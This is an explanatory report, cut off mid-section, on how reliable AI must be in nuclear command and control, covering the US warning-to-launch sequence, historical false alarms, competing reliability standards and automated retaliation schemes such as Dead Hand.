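# How Reliable Must AI Be in Nuclear Command and Control?

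## How are nuclear decisions made, and where does AI enter?

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons by a national leader. It includes watching for an attack, planning possible strikes, deciding whether to use the weapons, and giving the orders that follow. Computers have supported this work since the 1950s. Armed forces are now considering newer artificial intelligence (AI), which learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, for parts of the same work. Officials and analysts agree that any AI used in this setting must be reliable, but they seldom say how reliable, or by what measure. No single figure could serve for every use, because an error in predicting when a radar will need repair does a different kind of damage from an error in warning a president's advisers of incoming missiles.

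The United States has published more about its arrangements than any other nuclear state, and most analysis rests on the American case.

### Authority and machinery

American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2) from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC2 is the president's authority to direct nuclear operations through an established chain of command. NC3 is the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which the president exercises that authority. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls NC2 the "ways" and NC3 the "means". For example, a decision to put bombers on alert belongs to NC2, while the satellite link that carries the order belongs to NC3. Many writers use "NC3" loosely for both.

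The US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network is large, and much of it is old. Some estimates put it at 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on running and modernising them from 2025 through 2034. Different services built the network up over decades without a single design, according to Cortino and Murphy (2026) in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. Most of the systems also support conventional operations, as Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, and some missile warning radars also serve missile defence. This overlap makes it hard to say whether a given AI project is a nuclear one.

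The Pentagon divides NC2 into five functions.

| Function | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying and maintaining nuclear forces | Software that reports which forces are ready, so that nobody has to poll the bases |
| Planning | Drawing up and revising plans for nuclear use | Writing the strike options from which a president would choose |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, threats and world events | An infrared satellite that detects missile launches |
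| Decision-making | Review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons | An emergency conference between the president and advisers |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to use, halt or disable weapons | A coded order to a missile crew |

Other official lists divide the work differently. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, gives the list from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy. It combines warning and "attack characterization" into one item and replaces "planning" with "adaptive nuclear planning". Saltini and colleagues emphasize the word "adaptive", which they take to mean a move away from fixed strike plans and towards software that keeps generating and re-ranking options as intelligence comes in. If they are right, AI could enter through planning as well as warning, though the item in the review doesn't mention such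 software.

Nuclear command and control must meet two demands. Positive control means that the weapons always work when the president orders their use, and negative control means that nobody can ever use them without that order. Officers call the pair the "always/never" rule. The demands conflict, because any lock that stops an unauthorised launch could also stop an authorised one. Nuclear surety, the official programme for keeping the weapons safe, secure and under control, exists to meet both demands at once, and Hays describes it as "leaving no margin for error".

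Both demands concern the link between the president's order and the weapon, not whether the president's reasons for giving the order were true. If a president ordered a launch in response to an attack that was not happening, the launch would still satisfy both positive and negative control, because the weapons would work as ordered and nobody would have used them without authority. Most of the AI now under discussion would help inform the president's decision, and the always/never rule is of little use as a standard for that role.

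### From a launch to an order

Suppose that a missile leaves a silo in Asia, bound for North America.

An infrared satellite detects a missile's hot exhaust within minutes of liftoff. The current satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, which the Air Force began deploying in 2011. Processing units on the ground compare the signal with preset thresholds, such as the size of the heat signature or the shape of a ballistic path. A signal that crosses them sets off an alert.

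After the motor burns out, ground-based radars continue tracking the missile. Cortino and Murphy list sites in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom. The radars also satisfy a rule called dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service says requires an attack warning to draw on "two independent information sources using different physical principles". Sunlight glinting off high cloud can resemble a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. A flock of birds or a faulty radar processor can cause a false radar detection, but neither produces a flash of heat. A single natural event or broken part should therefore not cause a false detection in both systems.

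The rule adds delay because a radar cannot detect a missile that is still below its horizon. Published accounts differ on when the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system triggers an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Congressional Research Service describes the rule as applying to the assessment that goes to the president and military leaders, which would let duty officers start work after only one sensor had reported a threat.

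In the next stage, assessment, a network called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment merges the satellite and radar data with data from sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado, then judge whether an attack is under way. They want to know how many missiles there are, where they came from, where they will land, and whether the sensors are working properly.

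If the warning is not dismissed, more people join the call. In Cold War procedure, a threat assessment conference brought senior commanders onto a secure line and let them take precautions, such as readying bomber crews. A missile attack conference then brought in the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces uses a broader term, "emergency communications conference," for a call that the president and the secretary of defense would join. An attack or merely "an anomalous event" would be enough to trigger it.

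The president hears the assessment and a short briefing on possible responses. Planners wrote those responses long before, so in practice the president chooses one of them or none. The president has sole authority to decide, so no other official has to agree. Advisers may give their views, but they must transmit and carry out the president's order.

A command centre then turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short coded order to the forces. Strategic Command, the military headquarters responsible for nuclear operations, can send it from its Global Operations Center in Omaha. Airborne command posts provide a backup, and E-6B aircraft can relay the message to submarines. Crews in missile launch centres, submarines and bombers use codes they hold to check that the order is authentic, but they cannot check whether the warning behind it was true. At least two people must act together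 to launch, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile once it has left its silo.

All of this has to happen before the incoming missile lands. According to public estimates, an intercontinental missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile from a submarine close to the coast about 15. Cortino and Murphy trace the problem to 1957, when the Soviet Union developed a missile that could reach the continental United States in under half an hour. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on nuclear command explains that if a president wanted to retaliate before the warheads damaged American weapons or the command system, identifying, assessing, communicating, deciding and launching would all have to be finished before impact. Detection and confirmation use up the first minutes, and transmission and launch the last, so analysts commonly estimate that the president would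 have fewer than ten minutes to decide.

That short window applies to one scenario, launch on warning, in which the president acts before the first detonation. The pressure to launch that early comes from the land-based missiles, which sit in silos whose positions an enemy knows. Submarines at sea would survive a first strike, so a president could also wait to see whether the warheads were real. Many nuclear crises would not begin with a missile launch. Shanahan notes that leaders in some scenarios would have days or weeks to deliberate. In such a crisis, they would rely less on the satellite-and-radar sequence and more on intelligence reports about an opponent's forces and intentions, so they would be exposed to different software.

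### Four kinds of software

People who disagree about AI in nuclear systems are often talking about different programs. Four kinds matter here.

Rule-based software follows instructions that people wrote in advance, such as "raise an alert if the heat signature exceeds this value and the object follows a ballistic path". The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace an error to the line of code that caused it. Such software has been used throughout the warning system for decades. Its predecessor was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment of the 1950s, one of the earliest computer networks, which linked air-defence radars to the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that missile warning systems still use rule-based methods to identify a launch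 and its trajectory, and that human operators then validate the result.

This kind of automation extends well beyond the sensors. Saltini and colleagues describe algorithms that characterise a threat from merged sensor data, and decision-assistance software at NORAD and Strategic Command that lays out options and their consequences for leaders short of time. Other programs can quickly generate an authenticated launch message once a person has decided. None of these systems makes the launch decision. The decision-assistance software is a decision support system in the usual sense, meaning that it gathers, sorts or assesses information, or recommends options, while a person makes the decision.

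A trained classifier gets its rule from examples. Engineers give it many labelled sensor records, some of missiles and some of other things, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The classifier can then detect patterns too subtle for anyone to write down, but nobody can fully state the rule it has learned. Its accuracy on new cases also depends on how much they resemble the examples. This is a problem for missile warning because there are no records of a large nuclear attack to train it on.

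The clearest published case close to nuclear warning is software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still described the benefits conditionally: operators could rule out false alarms faster "if successful". The history of false alarms explains the purpose of such a filter, but it can also mistakenly discard the track of a real missile.

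Sensor fusion, which combines data from many sensors into one picture, is further along. NORAD's Pathfinder tool draws on more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Before Pathfinder, the data stayed in separate systems and no operator had the whole picture. Mishra and Reiner say it enhances early warning and report that it has helped operators assess threats faster, but they give no figure for how often the fused picture is wrong.

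A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. It can summarise intelligence reports, answer questions about them or draft a briefing. Its errors are harder to count than a classifier's because it does not choose from a fixed list of outputs. For example, a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead because of what it leaves out.

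Institutions that work on nuclear weapons are testing language models. Under an agreement with OpenAI, cleared researchers at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories test its reasoning models, including on nuclear scenarios. Anthropic has a classified collaboration with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees those laboratories, to evaluate the performance and risks of its Claude models in the nuclear domain. Saltini and colleagues conclude from these partnerships, and from Strategic Command's public enthusiasm, that advanced AI is very probably already being integrated into NC3. The partnerships are weak evidence for that, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads and do scientific research but do not run the warning network. Testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons also does not mean that anyone has decided to put it in a command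 centre.

An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that can use other software and carry out a series of steps without a person approving each one. Published work on agents in nuclear systems still discusses future uses. Mishra and Reiner expect teams of specialised agents to merge intelligence sources and generate courses of action in seconds. Shanahan thinks it "highly likely" that military operations and intelligence analysis will eventually use agents, but sees "enormous risks" in using them for nuclear operations. An agent that learns as it goes and takes initiative without human oversight becomes difficult to predict or control. Constraints would help, but Shanahan expects that enforcing limits on an agent will be far harder than directing it towards a task.

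### The 2026 warning project

A recent American effort shows how unclear the boundaries of the nuclear system are. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, was inviting companies to propose prototypes for a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, with responses due on 24 September. The system would use AI to combine satellite imagery, radar feeds, live video and classified intelligence reports into a constantly updated account of space and missile threats.

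The Defense Innovation Unit requires results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. Its accuracy requirements are much vaguer. It wants "high-confidence notifications" even when data are poor, and it will favour companies that can show "significant" improvements over existing systems, but it sets no maximum rate of false alarms or missed attacks. It also requires transparent reasoning, a record of where the data came from and a confidence score on each alert. These scores help only if they are well calibrated, meaning that alerts with 90 per cent confidence prove right about 90 per cent of the time, but the published requirements set no target for calibration.

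The output would go to human analysts and, through direct machine-to-machine connections, to "automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". The project description does not mention nuclear warning. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) covered the project as missile defence, while Agahi discusses it as part of the future of nuclear early warning. Both readings are defensible, since the same radars can serve both missions and an incoming missile's payload is not obvious. The project is currently a request for prototypes, though a successful one could lead to a production contract without another competition.

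### Is AI already in nuclear command?

In September 2025, Mishra and Reiner wrote that automation and AI have been "integral to nuclear weapons systems and operations for decades". That same month, Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state "intends to integrate AI directly in its NC3 systems" or in its formal decision-making procedures.

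The sources conflict mostly because they define "AI" differently. Mishra and Reiner include rule-based software and expert systems, which apply stored human knowledge through fixed rules, so by their definition AI has been part of early warning since the Cold War. Agahi calls the same warning systems "semi-automated" and reserves "AI" for what might be added to them. Shanahan is concerned with computer vision, language models and agents, all of which learn from data. The word "directly" narrows the claim further. Shanahan regards the *indirect* integration of AI, through intelligence and conventional systems next to the nuclear network, as "all but certain".

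The word "intends" is harder to defend. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that the command "will use" AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also spoke of opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", while promising that a human would stay in the loop. Shanahan quotes part of that testimony in the same article. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review had not mentioned AI, as Mishra and Reiner observe, and had referred only to new technologies for information display and data analysis.

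Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, has kept to the same course. In August 2026 he told an intelligence conference in Florida that AI would support key decisions and would not replace the people who make them. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he wanted AI to flag early signs of change for analysts and run quick wargames for leaders, and said that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in bringing new technologies into service. According to Breaking Defense's *No such thing as a regional conflict anymore stratcom chief says* (2026), he also warned that adversaries could use frontier AI to support targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines". Commanders who expect less time to decide have a reason to want faster analysis.

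The public record therefore supports a narrower claim than either of the two. Rule-based automation is old and widespread, and American commanders have said openly that they want machine learning in decision support. There is still little public evidence that a trained model already helps to decide whether a missile warning is real. Pathfinder is the closest working example, and Northrop Grumman's track filter was still in development when it was last described. The published material on language models and agents inside the formal nuclear chain consists of forecasts and warnings.

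### Other nuclear states

Other countries' systems differ in ways that would change how AI is used and what happens when it errs. Saltini and colleagues group Russia with the United States because both run vast Cold War networks that link hundreds of nodes under a single decision-maker, and both must replace ageing parts while keeping the system running. China has a simpler network and less old hardware, so it could adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan place nuclear authority in collective bodies, each under its prime minister. India's has a political council supported by an executive council, while Pakistan's works through a military staff called the Strategic Plans Division. Both countries keep their command hubs close to the political centre and have less infrastructure, which raises the concern that a single failure could disable the whole system.

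Distance also matters, because a missile fired between neighbouring countries arrives much sooner than one that crosses an ocean. That may not leave enough time for a sequence like the American one, with its successive checks and conferences.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Even for the United States, Saltini and colleagues had to infer what several subsystems do from open literature, because much of the detail is classified. Shanahan's "no evidence" is therefore more informative about the United States than about China or Pakistan. The United States publishes budgets, testimony and calls for prototypes, and a plan to put AI in its warning system would probably leave some trace in them, whereas a similar plan in China or Pakistan might leave no public trace.

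## Why do experts insist that AI in nuclear systems must be reliable?

SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) lists reliability first among the serious concerns about AI in nuclear command, control and communications, ahead of transparency and human oversight. The argument for requiring reliability has four premises. All four would also hold for a warning system that used only conventional software, though machine learning makes some of them more pressing.

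A nuclear strike does enormous harm that nobody can reverse. People tolerate failures elsewhere because they can recover from them. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading systems took about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, but the market recovered.

There is little time to check a warning, and an attack could shorten it. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), pointed out in their investigation *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that missiles from submarines could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts. The people checking a warning might then lose the equipment they needed.

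Past experience is of little help in recognizing a nuclear missile attack, because no country has ever launched one. Warning crews get practice only in dismissing alarms. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine missile display conferences, the lowest level of conference call between command posts, and another 78 because a detection might have threatened North America. None of those detections was an attack. Missile launches are familiar, and in 1980 satellites identified them by comparing their heat signatures with those of earlier Soviet missiles. But nobody has a record of how a real attack would look across all the sensors at once, with some jammed or destroyed.

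An adversary also has reasons to cause errors. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. GovCIO Media reported that in August 2026 Admiral Correll of Strategic Command described jamming and deception against communications and sensors as a current threat. A failure rate measured in peacetime would understate the danger, because ordinary faults occur at random and an opponent would choose the worst moment.

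### What machine learning adds

A trained model's conclusions are hard to question because nobody can fully state the rule it has learned. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) explains that the model can supply a statistical reason for its conclusions but not a causal one. An officer with a few minutes to find out why the system reports an attack may need a causal reason.

Paul Scharre, who once led a Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons, focused on unfamiliar inputs in a debate covered by Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* in early 2025. He argued that self-driving cars still sometimes hit parked fire trucks despite having abundant real-world data, which a model for nuclear war would lack. He worried most about a system that performs well in peacetime, so that people stop checking it, and then gives confident wrong answers in a crisis. He also said that AI cannot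 respond flexibly to novel conditions. That claim is too strong for today's general-purpose models, which solve many unfamiliar problems, but the risk is serious for a classifier trained on a narrow set of sensor records.

An AI system trusted with nuclear decisions would also have to withstand opponents who tamper with its input data. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that this kind of robustness has "historically proven very challenging".

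These are differences of degree. Conventional computers have also failed in ways nobody could explain and on inputs nobody had expected, as the best-known false alarms of the Cold War show.

### November 1979: a test on the live display

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's warning display falsely showed a mass Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow sent simulated missiles to the live display. Investigators never confirmed newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of work, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the "precise mode of failure", and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

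The false picture also appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. An officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, without the president aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces also went on full alert. Defense Secretary Harold Brown contradicted this in a memorandum to President Carter that same month, which Odom (1979) forwarded within the White House in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had a motive to reassure, but he also had direct access to the forces' reports.

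Sensor data that bypassed the faulty display stopped the alarm. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles on the display. Brown wrote that the conference had judged the threat spurious in under six minutes. According to a headline in a later National Security Archive collection, however, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles. If the headline is right, the checks worked more slowly than Brown led Carter to believe.

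### June 1980: a faulty chip

Seven months later, the fault lay in the link between NORAD and the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent them filler messages to prove that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack message, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A chip worth less than fifty cents failed and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's staff could not see this because they had no display of what their system was sending.

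Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, used declassified documents to reconstruct the events of 3 June 1980. At about 2:25 a.m. Washington time, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. By one account, SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. At 2:37 the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and two minutes later the duty officer there called a missile display conference.

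NORAD judged the information false at 2:40. Nine minutes later, the Pentagon duty officer still raised the call to a threat assessment conference, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off. SAC ended its alert at 2:58, 33 minutes after the first false reading.

Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern an attack would produce, and different posts had different numbers. The senators explained the late conference as a way to close the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig calls this explanation "way too generous" and thinks the officers put their checklists ahead of their judgement. The events of 6 June support his reading. NORAD was running the equipment in its 3 June configuration to find the fault when the error returned, and SAC again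 sent its crews to their aircraft. SAC then kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the conference ended.

It is still uncertain how close either American alarm came to the president. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, recounted a story told by Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, called him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom rang again with the news that no other warning system had detected a launch. The National Security Archive placed the episode in November 1979, but Kimball places it on 3 June 1980, which fits the hour of that alarm. On either date, these private calls would have brought the alarm closer to Carter than the official conferences did.

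### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

In the Soviet case, the satellite itself supplied the false signal. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow where staff checked warnings from a satellite system that had been in service for less than a year. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out the probable cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana had lined up, and high clouds reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted sunlight, but near the equinox that angle exposed the satellite to a much stronger reflection.

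Petrov reasoned that the United States would open a war with a massive strike, not five missiles, and reported the alarm as false. The popular claim that this decision alone prevented a nuclear war is doubtful. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically. Several more levels of command stood above the bunker, and Soviet plans called for retaliation after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, not in response to a satellite alarm. Petrov's reasoning also depended on a guess about American strategy, and would have been wrong if a real attack had begun with a few missiles.

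### What the false alarms prove

None of these systems used machine learning, so the cases cannot show how often AI would fail. But they suggest that warning systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee, and that repairing one fault does little to prevent the next. After November 1979, the Air Force barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without notice. Brown told Carter that this had eliminated the chance of a repeat, but a faulty chip then caused another false attack warning.

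The people involved had a mixed record. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people had recognised the errors and prevented any irrevocable step. But people had also designed a filler message that looked like an attack, and run tests too close to a live system. The congressional auditor GAO criticised poor management and unsuitable computers in *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, and in 1985 it attributed the false warnings to lax test procedures as well as the chip. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, adds that the same alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis.

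People caught these errors using clues that an AI system could remove by merging every feed into one coherent assessment. In both American cases, officers could compare the false display with separate data from the sensors. The errors were also crude. The counts jumped about, the command posts disagreed, and in the Soviet case the supposed attack was absurdly small. Podvig asks readers to imagine the same officers looking at a single merged assessment instead of a row of numbers. A call to NORAD might not help them if NORAD did not know how the software had produced the assessment. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", and the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* likewise calls the principle necessary but insufficient.

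Lin goes further and argues that an AI system integrating all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 simulation for a real attack. Lin reasons that a realistic training tape contains all the sensor data a real attack would produce, so only someone who looked beyond the sensors could recognise it as false. The argument is sound for a simulation that replaces every feed. In 1979, however, the simulation reached NORAD's display while the satellites and radars continued to show no attack. An AI with access to those separate feeds could have detected the contradiction, perhaps faster than the officers did, but one that received only NORAD's processed output could not have. The danger therefore depends heavily on which data the AI receives and on whether people keep a source of information that does not pass through it.

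### An absolute standard or a comparison

The strictest position is that no error is acceptable. Shanahan writes that in nuclear operations "the standard for accuracy and reliability is absolute", and recommends the precautionary principle, which would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to add the AI. Scharre also asks for "zero tolerance for failures". The demand is older than the technology, as the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter after the November 1979 alarm that "there should be no errors in such matters". Brown, by contrast, warned Carter in June 1980 that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert, and put his confidence in the people who read the data.

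Brown was more realistic about machines. Nobody has ever built a warning system without errors, so an absolute standard, taken literally, would rule out the existing network along with any AI. The standard makes more sense if it means that the failure of one component should never be enough to cause a launch. Shanahan does not treat the standard as a ban on all AI either, and expects AI to be useful at low risk in warhead design and weapon safety.

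Lin prefers to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each use separately. He sees AI as another way of programming a computer, one that could be used anywhere the nuclear enterprise already uses computers, including auto-complete in a clerk's word processor. He gives six conditions that make a use less risky. Lin himself considers predictive maintenance one of the safer uses; the right-hand column below applies the same conditions to missile warning.

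| Condition that lowers the risk | Predicting when a part will fail | Judging whether a missile warning is real |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | Yes, usually an inconvenience | No |
| Commercial firms do something similar | Yes | Not closely |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | A few minutes at most |
| The output can be compared with a known truth | Yes, the part fails or it lasts | For test launches, but not for an attack |
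| Users can carry on without the AI | Yes | Only if crews keep their other displays and skills |
| An independent safeguard can limit the damage | Yes, through ordinary inspections | Partly, through separate sensors and human review |

Lin says that the six conditions have no common scale, so nobody can add them into a score. A use that meets more of them is more likely to make sense. The method sorts easy cases from hard ones well but gives no threshold for the hard ones. A missile-warning classifier could fail most of the conditions and still be better than what it replaced.

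Lin also ties the risk to a country's forces and plans. Because missiles in silos create the pressure to launch early, a false warning is more dangerous to a country that relies on them. Retiring those missiles would reduce the potential damage from a false warning, even if no sensor became more accurate. How reliable a warning system must be therefore depends partly on what the government intends to do when it receives a warning.

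American commanders base their case for AI on its benefits. In October 2024 General Cotton said that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* recalled. Correll wants AI to flag early signs of change, which would leave more time to warn leaders. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who debated Scharre, argued that every minute people spend working out what is happening leaves one less for deciding what to do. Faster classification and trajectory prediction would give some of that time back.

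How much time the president gains depends on how far officers trust the machine. Rechecking its work would use up most of the minutes it saves, but if officers pass its answer straight on, the president gets more time to think about information that nobody has verified. Correll's example of early signs is easier to defend, because an analyst who has days to work can discard a mistaken flag with little harm done.

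Supporters can also reply that the people and equipment already in place are unreliable, and that AI should only have to be more reliable than they are. Shanahan concedes that humans "are and will forever remain highly fallible", though he denies that this automatically favours AI. The older equipment sets a low standard in some respects. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, and nobody had kept records of it before June 1980.

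Comparison is the right test in principle, since a government must choose between actual arrangements. It should compare the whole warning process with and without the AI, because adding a machine changes what people do. For example, they may accept its output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. The government should also look at the kinds of error involved. Four alarms rose to a threat assessment conference in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Two were the November simulation and the June chip failure. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom later described that night's telephone call as "chilling". In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four real missiles in a training exercise, and one of them led to an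 unusual prediction of where it might land. A better classifier might have helped with the rocket body and perhaps with the exercise, but not with the chip failure, which corrupted the message after the analysis was complete.

### Assured retaliation and the appeal of automation

Besides mistaken use, nuclear planners fear that their weapons will not work when needed. Guarding against one danger can make the other more likely, a tension the always/never rule reflects. Hart and Goldwater described this problem in the satellites, which had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without flooding the crews with irrelevant signals.

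The Soviet Union took the wish for assured retaliation much further with Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a junior officer in a protected bunker. An enemy could no longer hope to escape retaliation by killing the leaders first. But a false detection combined with a broken link would have left the decision to one isolated crew. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz note that two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want the United States to build its own version. Lin, however, finds "no serious proposal" to entrust a computer with the launch decision itself.

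Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation could also make threats more effective. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer would not hold back for that reason unless someone programmed it to, so giving it the decision could make the threat more believable, like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

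The scenario in their experiments is a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin keeps the final decision, while in the other Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

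| Sample | Design | Believed chance of Russian nuclear use | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the UK public, September 2023 | Each person read one version | More than 12 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation; 20% strongly opposed defying Putin, against 10.9% |
| About 1,060 members of the UK public, February 2024 | Each person read one version, with milder wording | Higher with automation | Lower with automation, but not significantly |
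| 117 UK members of Parliament, October 2024 | Each member read both versions, in random order | About 39% in both versions | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |

The results for members of Parliament are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. They thought nuclear use equally likely in both versions, yet were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members felt less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or expected backing down to be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. The researchers also told all three samples that the system was definitely switched on, which a real government would struggle to establish in a crisis. The study suggests only that automation may give a government some extra leverage, at least if its opponent believes the system is on.

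Automation raised the first public sample's estimate of the chance of an accidental Russian launch by more than 13 percentage points, but did not significantly change the estimate among members of Parliament. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident could itself persuade the target to back down. A government that uses its arsenal to coerce others could then benefit if they believe its launch system is unreliable, and would have less reason to prove them wrong.

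## How could an AI error reach a head of state?

An AI system with no control over weapons can still contribute to their use by changing what a leader believes is happening or which responses advisers propose. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that AI in intelligence, targeting and decision support could influence how leaders interpret warnings, judge an opponent's intentions and weigh their options.

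An AI error could reach a head of state by five main routes, which differ in who sees the output first and how long that person has to question it. The list below is based on the American decision sequence and analysts' proposals, not on an official study.

| Route | First recipient | What the recipient can check | Time to check | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or missed detection of an attack | Missile-warning officers | A different type of sensor, and whether the equipment is working | Minutes at most | Dual phenomenology against false alarms; unfiltered sensor data against missed attacks |
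| Wrong assessment of an opponent's intent | Intelligence analysts, then advisers | Other sources, past exercises, and the opponent's own explanation | Hours to weeks, or minutes once missiles are in flight | A competing assessment, or a hotline call |
| Triage that hides information | Analysts and command-centre staff | Only what the software displays, unless they search the rest | Minutes to days | Regular human review of discarded items |
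| Planning tools that shape the menu | Military planners, then the president's advisers | The assumptions behind each option, and what is missing | Months in peacetime, hours or less in a crisis | Review of plans before a crisis begins |
| Unlabelled output from another system | Whoever compiles the nuclear assessment | Very little, unless the source is traceable | Often days, but nobody knows there is anything to check | A record of origin and uncertainty that stays with the finding |

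### False and missed detections

*Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) explains that AI is attractive partly because it could vet possible missile launches before anyone informs military and political leaders. But advanced models can hallucinate, confidently reporting something their data do not support. A model in the warning chain could therefore report a nonexistent missile or miss a real one.

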